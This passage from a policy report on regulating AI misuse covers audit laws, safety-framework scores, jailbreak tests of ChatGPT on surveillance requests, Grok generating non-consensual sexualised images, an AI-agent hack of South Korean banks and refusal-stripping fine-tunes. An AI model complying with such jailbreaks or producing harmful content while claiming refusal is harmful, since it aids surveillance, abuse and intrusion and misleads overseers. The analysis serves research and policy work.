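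The law makes that number impossible to work out. It covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people. Two employers can therefore use the same program and have different duties. Each employer decides whether the law applies to it, and applicants can't see how it decided. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance," meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others are breaking the law.

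Publishing an audit can also be riskier than withholding it. A ratio of 0.7 doesn't violate the city's law, but a rejected applicant could use it in a discrimination case. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or about $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination case may cost far more. Auditors told researchers in a related study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. That may be because the software was fair, but employers with bad results also had reason not to publish them.

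Even a published ratio can mislead, because many applicants don't state their sex or ethnicity. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, which gives a ratio of 0.84. Another 20 applicants don't state their sex, and none of them advance. If all 20 are women, the true rate for women is 35% (42 of 120), and the ratio falls to 0.7. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8 in this way.

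The city did little to find violations beyond taking complaints, and applicants seldom know enough about an employer's software to complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years and called enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. That department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department hadn't followed its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

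This back-check of the regulator found the same kind of failure that the engineering colleges had found among Gujarat's auditors. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. By November 2026 it had more money, more staff and a more aggressive approach to enforcement overall, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Neither change proves that it now checks hiring audits properly.

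The law changed some employers' behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some avoided the software altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Applicants to these companies avoid biased software but may instead face biased recruiters, whom the law doesn't require anyone to audit.

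A similar duty to look for misuse would need to define more clearly whom it covers. If the law covered only deployers that rely "substantially" on a model, the small firm whose invoicing program Martin used could decide that it was exempt. A threshold based on the number of customers would be easier for outsiders to check. The city also keeps no central register of audits, so researchers spent hundreds of hours searching company websites. A public register would cost little, and a missing entry would at least give an inspector somewhere to start.

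### What the safety frameworks promise

Frontier developers have less room to declare themselves exempt, because the state laws define coverage mainly by computing power and revenue. But they write their own safety frameworks, so they have discretion over what those contain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues) scored the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025, just before California's law took effect.

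The researchers scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. They gave supporting quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, one per company for each criterion.

The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A perfect score may be unrealistic for a young industry, but a company that matched the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where companies could copy established practices from other industries. For example, seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

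Many promises were too vague for an auditor to check. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most made major steps such as pausing development optional, with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". Some companies weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

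A low score doesn't prove that a company's safeguards are weak, because Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The scores also depend on judgement and on the choice of standard. The researchers work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies, and three of them helped write the risk-management proposal behind the criteria.

The evaluation can't show whether legal duties improve frameworks, but researchers could use it as a baseline and score the same companies again after a few years of enforcement. The companies' promises might become vaguer because they fear fines, or more precise because regulators ask questions. Comparing these companies with developers too small for the state laws to cover would help separate the effect of the laws from general progress in the industry.

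### What refusal rates leave out

A company can promise in a framework that its model will refuse dangerous requests, and can report how often it does. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain and Vincent, October 2026) showed why that refusal rate may be misleading. Between March and May, the researchers sent the public version of ChatGPT 110 requests related to surveillance and disinformation. Half were in plain language, and half used jailbreaks, such as a fictional story or a false claim of authority. One researcher read every answer and judged whether it gave substantial help.

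ChatGPT helped with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 jailbreaks. The plain requests concerned different tasks from the jailbreaks, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of jailbreaking. The results also varied widely by subject. ChatGPT helped with 11 of the 12 requests that combined several kinds of surveillance, but with only 8 of the 18 about disinformation and censorship.

In four answers, ChatGPT declined the request but still supplied code for a narrower version, which the researchers considered harmful. In others, it said it couldn't help and then described how such a system would work. An auditor who counted refusals would record all of these as successes for the safeguards. Two automated classifiers that researchers commonly use for such tests also rated all four answers with code as largely harmless.

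Even four answers out of 110 matter, because audits of weapons safeguards are meant to find very rare failures. In the earlier example, auditors made 600 attempts without a success, so the true success rate could be as high as 0.5%. If their software had missed one success, the upper limit would be about 0.8%. Auditors therefore need people to read at least some of the refusals as well as the answers that software flags.

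Hussain and Vincent developed their surveillance requests by trial and error to see what ChatGPT could produce, so the set isn't representative, and they don't claim that the model helps with two thirds of all such requests. They didn't compare the answers with what a web search would find, and many of the techniques have legitimate uses in security. OpenAI's public website doesn't disclose the exact version of the model, which makes the tests hard to repeat. Complying with a legal duty to disclose the version would cost little.

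OpenAI had already reported, in February 2025, banning accounts that had used ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring protests on social media. It linked the accounts to China. The tests more than a year later suggest that bans don't remove the need for better built-in safeguards, although nobody knows whether the model would have helped with those users' requests. The audits in Illinois probably won't examine this problem, because the state's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include ordinary surveillance.

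### Grok and the sexualised images

In one prominent case, a company tried both threatening users and changing its product within two weeks. Grok is a chatbot built into the social network X, and xAI owned both at the time. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to have Grok edit pictures other people had posted. Users replied to photographs of women, and sometimes children, with requests to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok published the results.

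The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Both figures may include images made with consent, because a picture doesn't show whether the person agreed.

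| Date in 2026 | What happened | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| January 3 | X warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would be treated like those who upload it | Users |
| January 9 | X limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers | Users' access |
| January 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok | The company |
| January 12 | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X | The company |
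| January 14 | X said it had stopped Grok's public account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers; California opened an investigation | The product and the company |
| January 26 | The European Commission opened a formal investigation | The company |

The warning to users didn't stop them from making sexualised images in large numbers. Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes, counted about 6,700 an hour over 24 hours on January 5 and 6. There might have been even more without the warning.

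The number of Grok images posted publicly on X fell substantially after X restricted the feature to subscribers, according to The New York Times. The restriction shut out most users and gave X payment details for the rest. It is unclear from the fall alone whether people stopped because they had lost access or because X could now identify them more easily. Public anger was also growing, and some users may have lost interest. Others may have moved to Grok's separate app and website, where they could still make images without a subscription. A count of public posts on X would miss those images.

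Tests after the technical restrictions suggest that this gap mattered. Reuters reporters asked Grok to sexualise photographs of themselves and colleagues, and told it that the people shown hadn't consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reuters found that Grok's public account was no longer producing such images on the same scale, but the chatbot still made them when asked.

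The regulators' influence is harder to judge. Malaysia lifted its block on January 23 and Indonesia on February 1, after receiving assurances about safeguards, so the blocks probably gave the company a reason to cooperate. When X announced its restrictions on January 14, Ofcom, California and the European Commission had not reached any findings, and the Commission had not yet opened its formal investigation. The threat of penalties may have influenced X, but so may the bad publicity. To separate these effects, investigators would need X's daily counts of requests, refusals and completed images, with separate figures for subscribers and other users, and for the public account and the app.

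## Do misusers move to open-weight models?

When one company refuses or bans a misuser, that person can try another company, steal someone else's access, or run an open-weight model that nobody monitors. This is called displacement. It reduces the benefit of both user monitoring and built-in safeguards, because a model that refuses to write a scam letter also gives the scammer a reason to leave. In the best-documented cases from 2026, though, hackers left only partly, combining Chinese models with American tools and services.

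### The attacks on South Korean banks

Between late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several South Korean financial firms and copied their customers' data. The main investigation is *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), by the US security company CrowdStrike. The attacker relied mostly on ARTEX, an AI agent that looks for weaknesses in networks. An engineer in China had published it for free on the code-sharing site GitHub earlier that year, for security testing. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user connects it to one, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026).

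According to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026), the attacker connected it mainly to DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The attacker also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and ran some of its sessions on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and on Grok 4.6.

| Tool | What the attacker used it for | Who else could have seen the requests |
|---|---|---|
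| ARTEX | Finding weaknesses and breaking in | Nobody, because it ran on the attacker's server |
| DeepSeek v4.1-flash | The main model behind ARTEX | Probably a reseller |
| GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 | Some Claude Code sessions | Whichever companies ran the models |
| Claude Code | Further sessions, including questions about selling the data | Anthropic, if a Claude model answered |

CrowdStrike traced the attacker through folders the attacker had left unprotected. It linked the attacks to a single internet address, where it found ARTEX and the first of these folders. A file in that folder contained a second address, in Hong Kong, and the server there held more open folders with the histories of Claude Code sessions. In one session, the user had asked for a security researcher's CV and supplied an age of 26, a university in Guangdong province, a home town and a Telegram account.

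*CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike couldn't firmly link these details to the attacker, and that a date of birth given earlier didn't match the age. The birth year was 2007, which would make the person 19 at most. A man who answered the phone number in CrowdStrike's report told Reuters he knew nothing about the matter. CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. It based this on the Chinese tool and the Chinese-language prompts, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). Many people outside China could have used both.

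*AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reported that regulators had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records by October 14. The records included names, contact details and resident registration numbers, which scammers can use. The regulators had found no evidence that account or card numbers leaked. They were still investigating whether one group had carried out all the attacks, so the total may overstate what this attacker did.

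*AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's view that the attacker got the tools from AI and the opening from weak security. Inspections support the point about security. The regulators reviewed 555 financial firms and found deficiencies in 130, such as missing security updates or no round-the-clock monitoring.

The mix of tools matters more to the question of displacement than the suspect's identity. DeepSeek and Zhipu AI both publish the weights of leading models, so a cautious hacker could have run everything on private machines. This one probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, so another company's computers processed the requests and could have logged them. The attacker also kept using Claude Code and asked it where people sell stolen Korean data, but that doesn't show that a Claude model answered. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude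 Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) notes that the news site BleepingComputer's report on the attacks doesn't say which model powered the remaining sessions. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's monitors noticed anything, because the company didn't respond to Reuters.

The attacker was therefore still using services that could monitor them. This gave several companies a chance to intervene, although each would have seen only part of the operation.

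### What other hackers use

Other threat reports describe similar mixtures. The security company Deepwatch reports on a campaign against governments and financial systems in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, which analysts attribute to suspected Chinese state-sponsored operators. The operators used DeepSeek-v4-pro together with Claude Code. The South Korean security company Genians found signs that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, has experimented with running models on its own machines. The group has also tried Cursor, a commercial programming tool.

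Some criminals want paid services enough to steal access to them, a practice called LLMjacking. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that one such campaign made nearly 200,000 API requests in two minutes. A thief with a stolen key avoids the identity check but not the scanning, because the provider still receives every request.

These reports probably understate how many hackers use open-weight models privately. Anthropic can study only people who use its services, and CrowdStrike saw the Korean attacker's sessions because the folders were open. A hacker who runs a model at home and protects the files may leave no sign that AI was involved. Anthropic found no hacking with Fable and Mythos, but it can't tell from its logs how many hackers had gone elsewhere.

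### A formula for displacement

A short formula helps to estimate how much displacement matters. Let *p* be the share of misusers that a measure blocks, *d* the share of those people who move elsewhere, and *c* the effectiveness of the substitute compared with the original service. If the harm was 1 before the measure, the harm left is:

(1 − p) + p·d·c

The first part comes from misusers whom the measure doesn't block, and the second from those who move. The fall in harm is therefore p × (1 − d·c).

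Suppose a measure blocks 60% of misusers, and 80% of those blocked move to an open-weight model that is 70% as effective. The remaining harm is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.736 of the original, so harm falls by 26%. If the open-weight model is 95% as effective, harm falls by only 14%. In both cases, the company could truthfully report 60% fewer misusers on its own service, but that figure would greatly overstate the benefit to the public.

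The substitute can be more effective than the original. A closed model may be more capable but refuse half of a hacker's requests, while an altered open-weight model refuses none. If *c* reached 1.25 and 80% of blocked users moved, the measure would prevent no harm.

The formula also treats all misusers as equally harmful. Suppose that 10 of every 100 misusers are professionals who cause half the harm, and that an identity check stops 65% of the amateurs but only 15% of the professionals. The check still blocks 60 people out of 100, but they cause only 40% of the harm. If, as before, 80% of the blocked users move to a substitute that is 70% as effective, harm falls by about 18% instead of 26%. Companies should therefore focus more on blocking the most harmful users than on blocking as many users as possible.

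### What age checks did to web searches

Nobody has measured what share of banned AI users move to another model. US age-verification laws offer a comparison. Since 2023, many states have required pornography sites to check visitors' ages, but some sites have ignored the requirement, so visitors can switch to those. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) used Google search data to compare states that passed these laws with a weighted mix of states that hadn't.

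Three months after the laws, searches for the largest complying site had fallen by 51%. Searches had risen by 48% for the largest non-complying site and by 24% for VPNs, which hide a user's location. People both moved to another site and looked for ways around the check.

These percentages don't show that nearly everyone moved, because they have different starting points. The non-complying site's gain would equal about 94% of the complying site's loss if people had originally searched for the two sites equally often, but only 47% if they had searched for the complying site twice as often. Searches also don't measure visits, and a person can search for both sites.

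The complying site, Pornhub, blocked all visitors in many of these states instead of checking their ages, so the fall reflects lost access as well as reluctance to show an ID. AI misusers might move less readily than these visitors did, because one pornography site replaces another more easily than a weak model replaces a strong one. But a fraudster has much more to lose than they did by giving a real name. The study supports taking displacement seriously, but it doesn't justify a particular value of *d* for AI.

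### How far behind are open-weight models?

The value of *c* depends partly on how capable the available open-weight models are. The most detailed public comparison for hacking is the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The institute gave models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it tested, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

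On a longer test, the models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The institute puts the overall gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The simulated network had no defenders, so the test doesn't measure how either kind of model would do against an alert security team.

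Other estimates are similar. In October 2026, *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, which the Korean attacker also used. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026, compared with about three in its October 2025 estimate. The groups use different tests, so it is hard to say whether the gap is closing. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

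A gap in months can't be translated directly into a value of *c*, because some tasks need more capable models than others. Models from years ago could have written Martin's letters, so a six-month gap doesn't hinder him. The Korean attacker's main model was apparently a light version of DeepSeek's, and it was good enough against firms that hadn't installed their updates. The gap matters most for tasks that only the newest models can do. The values below (60% of misusers blocked and 80% of those moving) are guesses.

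| Kind of misuse | Guess for *c* | Fall in harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack that only the newest closed models can help with | 0.1 | 55% |
| A long attack on a well-defended network | 0.7 | 26% |
| Scam letters, or attacks on poorly maintained systems | 0.95 | 14% |

This supports tiered access, but the benefit is temporary. If open-weight models match today's best closed models in about half a year, a measure in the first row will gradually lose its effect unless defenders use that time to fix their systems. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026.

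A lower price can make up for some of the difference in ability. At list prices, one run of AISI's network test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a hacker could run DeepSeek's model about 71 times for the price of one Claude run. The extra runs help a great deal if the model succeeds occasionally, but not if it can never complete a necessary step. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users.

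### Developer duties leak too

Misusers can avoid a well-regulated model as easily as a well-monitored service. Displacement therefore doesn't favour auditing developers over monitoring users, even though a law can require developers to make a model safe before anyone uses it.

A developer can add a filter to a closed model or withdraw it after finding a problem, but it can do neither to copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded. Misusers may not need to remove the built-in safeguards. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI's testers got past the refusal by trying again a few times.

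ARTEX shows how little a developer can do about misuse after publishing code. On October 8 its developer, who uses the name Autumn-27, announced that there would be no more public versions because of the misuse, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). The GitHub page was removed, but Bot Mutiny reports that English and Korean derivatives of the code were still available. The attacker had ignored the page's instruction not to test real systems.

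It may also be hard to enforce the law against the developer. Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models, and a court in California or Illinois would struggle to collect a fine from one that did no business there. The EU can order a developer to withdraw a model from its market, but the order won't delete copies already on computers in China.

Some of these models may fall below the legal thresholds anyway. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10^24 operations. That is less than 6% of the 10^26 operations at which the American state laws begin to apply, and below the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. Later models may have used more, but a threshold based on computation will keep missing developers that learn to build capable models with less of it.

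Other people can also change a model after its developer has met every duty. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* calls anyone who modifies another company's model a downstream developer. Some fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, and others build software around it. Fine-tuning can cheaply remove a model's refusals while leaving most of its abilities intact, and it can weaken refusals by accident even when the examples are harmless. Modifications can make a model more capable, too. In one study, most of the techniques improved test results more than using five times the training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

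Closed models can also be fine-tuned for misuse. Researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API to follow harmful instructions, though OpenAI could at least shut off such a model once it noticed.

### Rules for people who modify models

Lawmakers could place duties directly on downstream developers, such as testing a modified model for new dangerous abilities and reporting incidents. Deciding whom to cover is hard. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* notes that the model-sharing site Hugging Face reportedly hosts more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Most of their developers pose no special danger, and some are students or tiny firms that couldn't afford a formal test.

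A computing threshold like the one in the EU's guidelines would miss changes that remove refusals using little computing power. It would also have missed ARTEX, which adds software to a model without training it. Alternatively, the law could cover anyone with reason to believe that a modification raised the risk to an unacceptable level. This would include such low-compute changes, but honest developers may not know whether they are covered, and careless ones can decide that they aren't. Employers in New York used similar uncertainty in the law on hiring software to conclude that it didn't apply to them.

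Another approach is to require the original developer to prevent dangerous modifications. A company that lets customers fine-tune a closed model can restrict which changes they make and test the result before running it. But it can't foresee every modification, and it may forbid useful ones because it fears penalties. For example, a hospital might be unable to adapt a model for its patients because a criminal could have used the same feature.

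Governments could also issue voluntary guidance or clarify when a downstream developer is liable for harm. This would cost honest firms the least but would have little effect on anyone who meant to cause harm.

The paper recommends guidance for both original and downstream developers, along with duties on original developers to limit the risk from modifications. It would add narrow duties for downstream developers if they could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This order makes sense for legitimate companies, since it starts with the few large developers that regulators can inspect. It also fits the evidence, because the paper found surprisingly few verified cases in which a modification led to harm. Such cases are hard to prove, though, so the small number may be due more to the limits of investigation than to a low level of danger.

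None of these rules would stop someone who strips the refusals from a model at home and tells nobody. Criminal law already covers what that person does with the model, but it can be enforced only if the police find them. Duties on hosting companies, which Narayanan and Kapoor proposed for both open and closed models, might catch more misusers. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through a company that rents out access. If the Korean attacker's reseller had been under such a duty and taken it seriously, it might have noticed the attacks. Resellers in countries without the rule would not have to look for misuse, and might advertise that to customers.

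### Should some weights stay private?

An open-weight developer's last chance to prevent misuse is before it publishes the weights. The developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, which probably works better for biological weapons than for hacking, because much of hacking is ordinary programming. It can also test the model as misusers would have it, with the refusals removed and the best available software added. It would learn little about the versions criminals will use by testing only the unmodified model. If the modified model is too dangerous, the developer can keep the weights private or delay publishing them until defenders have had time to prepare.

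Papadatos of SaferAI, the group that scored the companies' safety frameworks, argues that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But the same capability often serves both attackers and defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. They can both be right, because Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new model to work within hours, while most hospitals and small banks don't.

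Open-weight models have benefits beyond security. An organisation can run one on its own systems and keep its data there, which addresses many of the objections to stored conversations. It can also adapt the model and rely on it not to change or disappear. Researchers, including those at AISI, need the weights for some kinds of safety work. A ban on publishing capable models would deny honest users these benefits and would not remove the copies criminals already have.

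Supporters of openness also argue that restrictions in one country achieve little. If the United States stopped its companies from publishing weights, hackers could still download GLM-5.3, and honest American firms might come to depend on Chinese models too. This is a strong objection to restricting models no better than those already available, because withholding them would hardly change *c*. The objection is much weaker for a model well ahead of every published one, because releasing it would give misusers something they couldn't get elsewhere, and no later rule could undo the release.

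A rule could therefore compare each new model with the best open-weight model available, and require stricter testing only when the new one is substantially more dangerous. Regulators would have to update the comparison every few months, and developers would argue about which tests to use. The rule would last only if Chinese companies followed a similar one, since a single release would raise the baseline for everyone. The White House has started with the easier part of the problem, a voluntary framework that reviews certain closed frontier models for their hacking abilities. The Next Web reports that it doesn't yet cover open-weight models.

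## What have customer checks achieved in banking and DNA synthesis?

The Bank Secrecy Act has required US banks to keep records of their customers for the government since 1970. Companies that make DNA to order also check who is buying. Banking has the longer and better documented history of customer checks, and many proposals for checking AI users borrow from it.

### How a bank's checks fit together

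Martin, the invented fraudster, needs a bank account to receive the bookkeepers' money. Before opening one, a bank verifies his identity and checks his name against sanctions lists. If he opens the account for a company, the bank must usually also find out who owns the company.

The bank's software then monitors the account. If a new account receives payments from forty unrelated firms and sends the money abroad the same day, the software will probably alert an employee. If the employee can't find an innocent explanation, the bank sends a suspicious-activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. The bank isn't allowed to tell Martin about it. FinCEN stores the report in a database that police and other agencies can search. Banks must also report cash transactions above $10,000, even when nothing looks wrong.

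Police can also send a suspect's name to thousands of institutions at once. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), 1,065 such requests about 6,883 suspects produced 64,259 positive responses that year. Over 7,200 institutions have registered to share information with each other about suspected money laundering or terrorism. AI companies could share information in the same way, since a person banned by one provider can otherwise switch to another.

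### What happens to the reports

Institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from just over 60,000 in 1996. They also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. According to FinCEN, only 11.7% of the criminal investigations that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, opened in 2025 began with a filing under the Bank Secrecy Act. But in 88.6% of them, the main suspect appeared in at least one filing. The reports therefore seem to help the IRS much more with investigating known suspects than with finding new ones.

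*28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, sums up its case against the system in its title. The comparison is unfair because most of the 28.7 million filings are routine cash reports, and the 275 is an estimate for the IRS alone. The estimate also seems to count only investigations that began with a suspicious-activity report. On that basis, the IRS opened one investigation for roughly every 17,500 suspicious-activity reports. Other agencies also opened investigations, but FinCEN doesn't say how many.

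Anthony's stronger argument is that if bank records are useful mainly after the police have a suspect, the police could get a warrant for them. The police may not know which of several thousand banks to ask, but that justifies a way to find a suspect's accounts, not sending the government millions of reports in advance. The equivalent for AI companies would be to keep logs for a limited time, answer warrants, and report only the most serious cases on their own initiative.

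Banks have good reason to report too much, because the law protects those that report and can penalise those that don't. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, say it is hard to tell how much of the growth in reports comes from this defensive reporting rather than from more fraud or better detection. They cite limited evidence that the volume of reports may now be counterproductive. This supports the worry that a duty on AI companies to report violent users would flood the police.

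Thresholds can also become outdated. The Treasury set the $10,000 limit for cash reports in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO, Congress's audit office, calculates that an inflation-adjusted limit would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have cut the number of reports by at least 90%. Law enforcement agencies looked at only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed between 2014 and 2023. A law that made AI companies report users could avoid this problem by requiring regular reviews of its threshold.

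### How much criminal money do the authorities recover?

Critics of the system often cite the share of criminal money that authorities recover. The estimates are all low, but they measure different things.

| Estimate | Money seized or recovered | Estimated criminal money | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, 2011 | About $3 billion, implied by the share | $1.6 trillion laundered in a year, worldwide | 0.2% |
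| Europol, 2016 | €1.2 billion a year finally confiscated | €110 billion a year in the EU | 1.1% |
| Europol, 2023 | About €4.1 billion seized, implied by the shares | €92–188 billion a year from nine criminal markets in the EU | 2.2–4.4%, which Europol lowers to under 2% |
| Pol, 2020 | $3 billion a year | $3 trillion a year, worldwide | 0.1% |

Paulic reports in *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion* that Europol lowered its 2023 figure because it considered even €188 billion an underestimate of organised crime's revenue. Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), puts compliance costs at more than $300 billion a year, over a hundred times what the authorities recover.

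The costs are uncertain too. An often-cited survey by LexisNexis, which sells compliance software, put them at $274 billion worldwide in 2022. But that figure covers all work against financial crime, some of which banks would do anyway to protect themselves. RegReport's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020) summarises a GAO study of 11 US institutions, in which identity checks accounted for 29% of compliance costs and reporting for 28%.

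The larger problem is that nobody knows how much criminal money exists. Judge and Kashyap point out that even with a perfect estimate, the recovery rate, which is the share of criminal money that police seize, would leave out deterrence. As an invented example, suppose criminals in each of two countries would launder $100 billion if there were no rules. In the first country, the rules deter nobody and the police seize $1 billion, a recovery rate of 1%. In the second, the rules deter $30 billion of laundering and the police seize $1 billion of the remaining $70 billion, a rate of about 1.4%. The rates are nearly the same, although the second country has reduced the criminals' money by 31% and the first by only 1%.

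Recovery rates also leave out convictions. A report filed today may help convict someone in three years even if the police never find the money. Judge and Kashyap cite a GAO survey of staff at six agencies, in which 72% had used the reports in existing investigations. They conclude that the system is better than no rules but achieves much less than it could. Their conclusion is plausible, but the survey doesn't show how many of those cases would have failed without the reports. Deterrence is even harder to measure, so supporters can't assume it is large.

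Recoveries are much higher when victims report a theft and the authorities act quickly. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN's Rapid Response Program received reports of $362.6 million in stolen funds. Its partners froze $182.2 million, or 50%, and returned $95.5 million of that to victims. Half of the frozen money came from business email compromise, the kind of fraud Martin commits. These cases aren't typical, because many victims notice the theft too late or never report it. Still, a bank can sometimes recover the money Martin steals, while an AI company can't take back a letter.

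### Asking 3,773 firms for an anonymous company

Researchers can test an identity check by posing as customers. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman did this with firms that set up shell companies, which exist on paper but have no real business. A criminal can open a bank account in a shell company's name, so international rules require that the authorities be able to find its real owner. In practice, the firm selling the company has to identify the buyer.

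The researchers invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 email enquiries to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted a company, asked about the price and the documents required, and stressed confidentiality. Some came from countries with little corruption, such as Norway. Others came from countries with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement. A third group worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities, a combination meant to suggest terrorist financing. The researchers assigned the emails at random, so any systematic difference in the replies came from the customer's profile.

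Of the firms that replied, 48% didn't ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identification. The table shows how firms in the international sample, few of which were American, treated the three kinds of customer.

| Response | Low-risk customer | Corruption risk | Terrorism risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered a company without identification | 8.7% | 8.9% | 5.4% |
| Asked for some identification | 35.3% | 29.1% | 26.4% |
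| Refused | 11.1% | 8.4% | 10.1% |
| Didn't reply | 44.9% | 53.6% | 58.1% |

Firms ignored the risky customers more often, but didn't refuse them more often. Most of the silence was unrelated to risk, since over 90% of the firms that hadn't replied also ignored a harmless follow-up message. A customer who looked corrupt could get an anonymous company about as easily as a Norwegian consultant could. The apparent terrorist had a harder time, but would still have succeeded after approaching 18 or 19 firms on average.

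Enforcement seems to matter more than wealth. A customer had to approach about 8 firms in rich countries to get an anonymous company, but about 25 in tax havens. No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered one without identification. Findley and colleagues note that several countries that regulate these firms had near-perfect records of compliance. In the United States, mentioning that the IRS enforces disclosure rules cut the share of enquiries that led to an anonymous offer from 11.1% to 7.6%. Internationally, reminding firms of the rule made no clear difference.

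The researchers never bought a company, so some firms might have asked for documents later. But the problem probably persisted. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment's second round, in 2020 and 2021, when about 10% of enquiries led to an offer without identification, compared with 8.7% in the first round. The samples differed, so the increase isn't good evidence that things got worse, but there was no sign of improvement after a decade of stricter rules.

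Some of those rules created public registers of company owners whose entries were not checked. For example, the British register listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. The United States began collecting owners' details in 2024, but according to GAO (2026), a March 2025 rule exempted about 99% of the entities that had been required to supply them.

AI companies that verify business customers have the same problem, as MiniMax's front company showed. The check works better if the provider also identifies the person who controls the company and asks for evidence that it does real business. Anthropic partly does this through its requirements for security firms.

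### Customers whom banks stop serving

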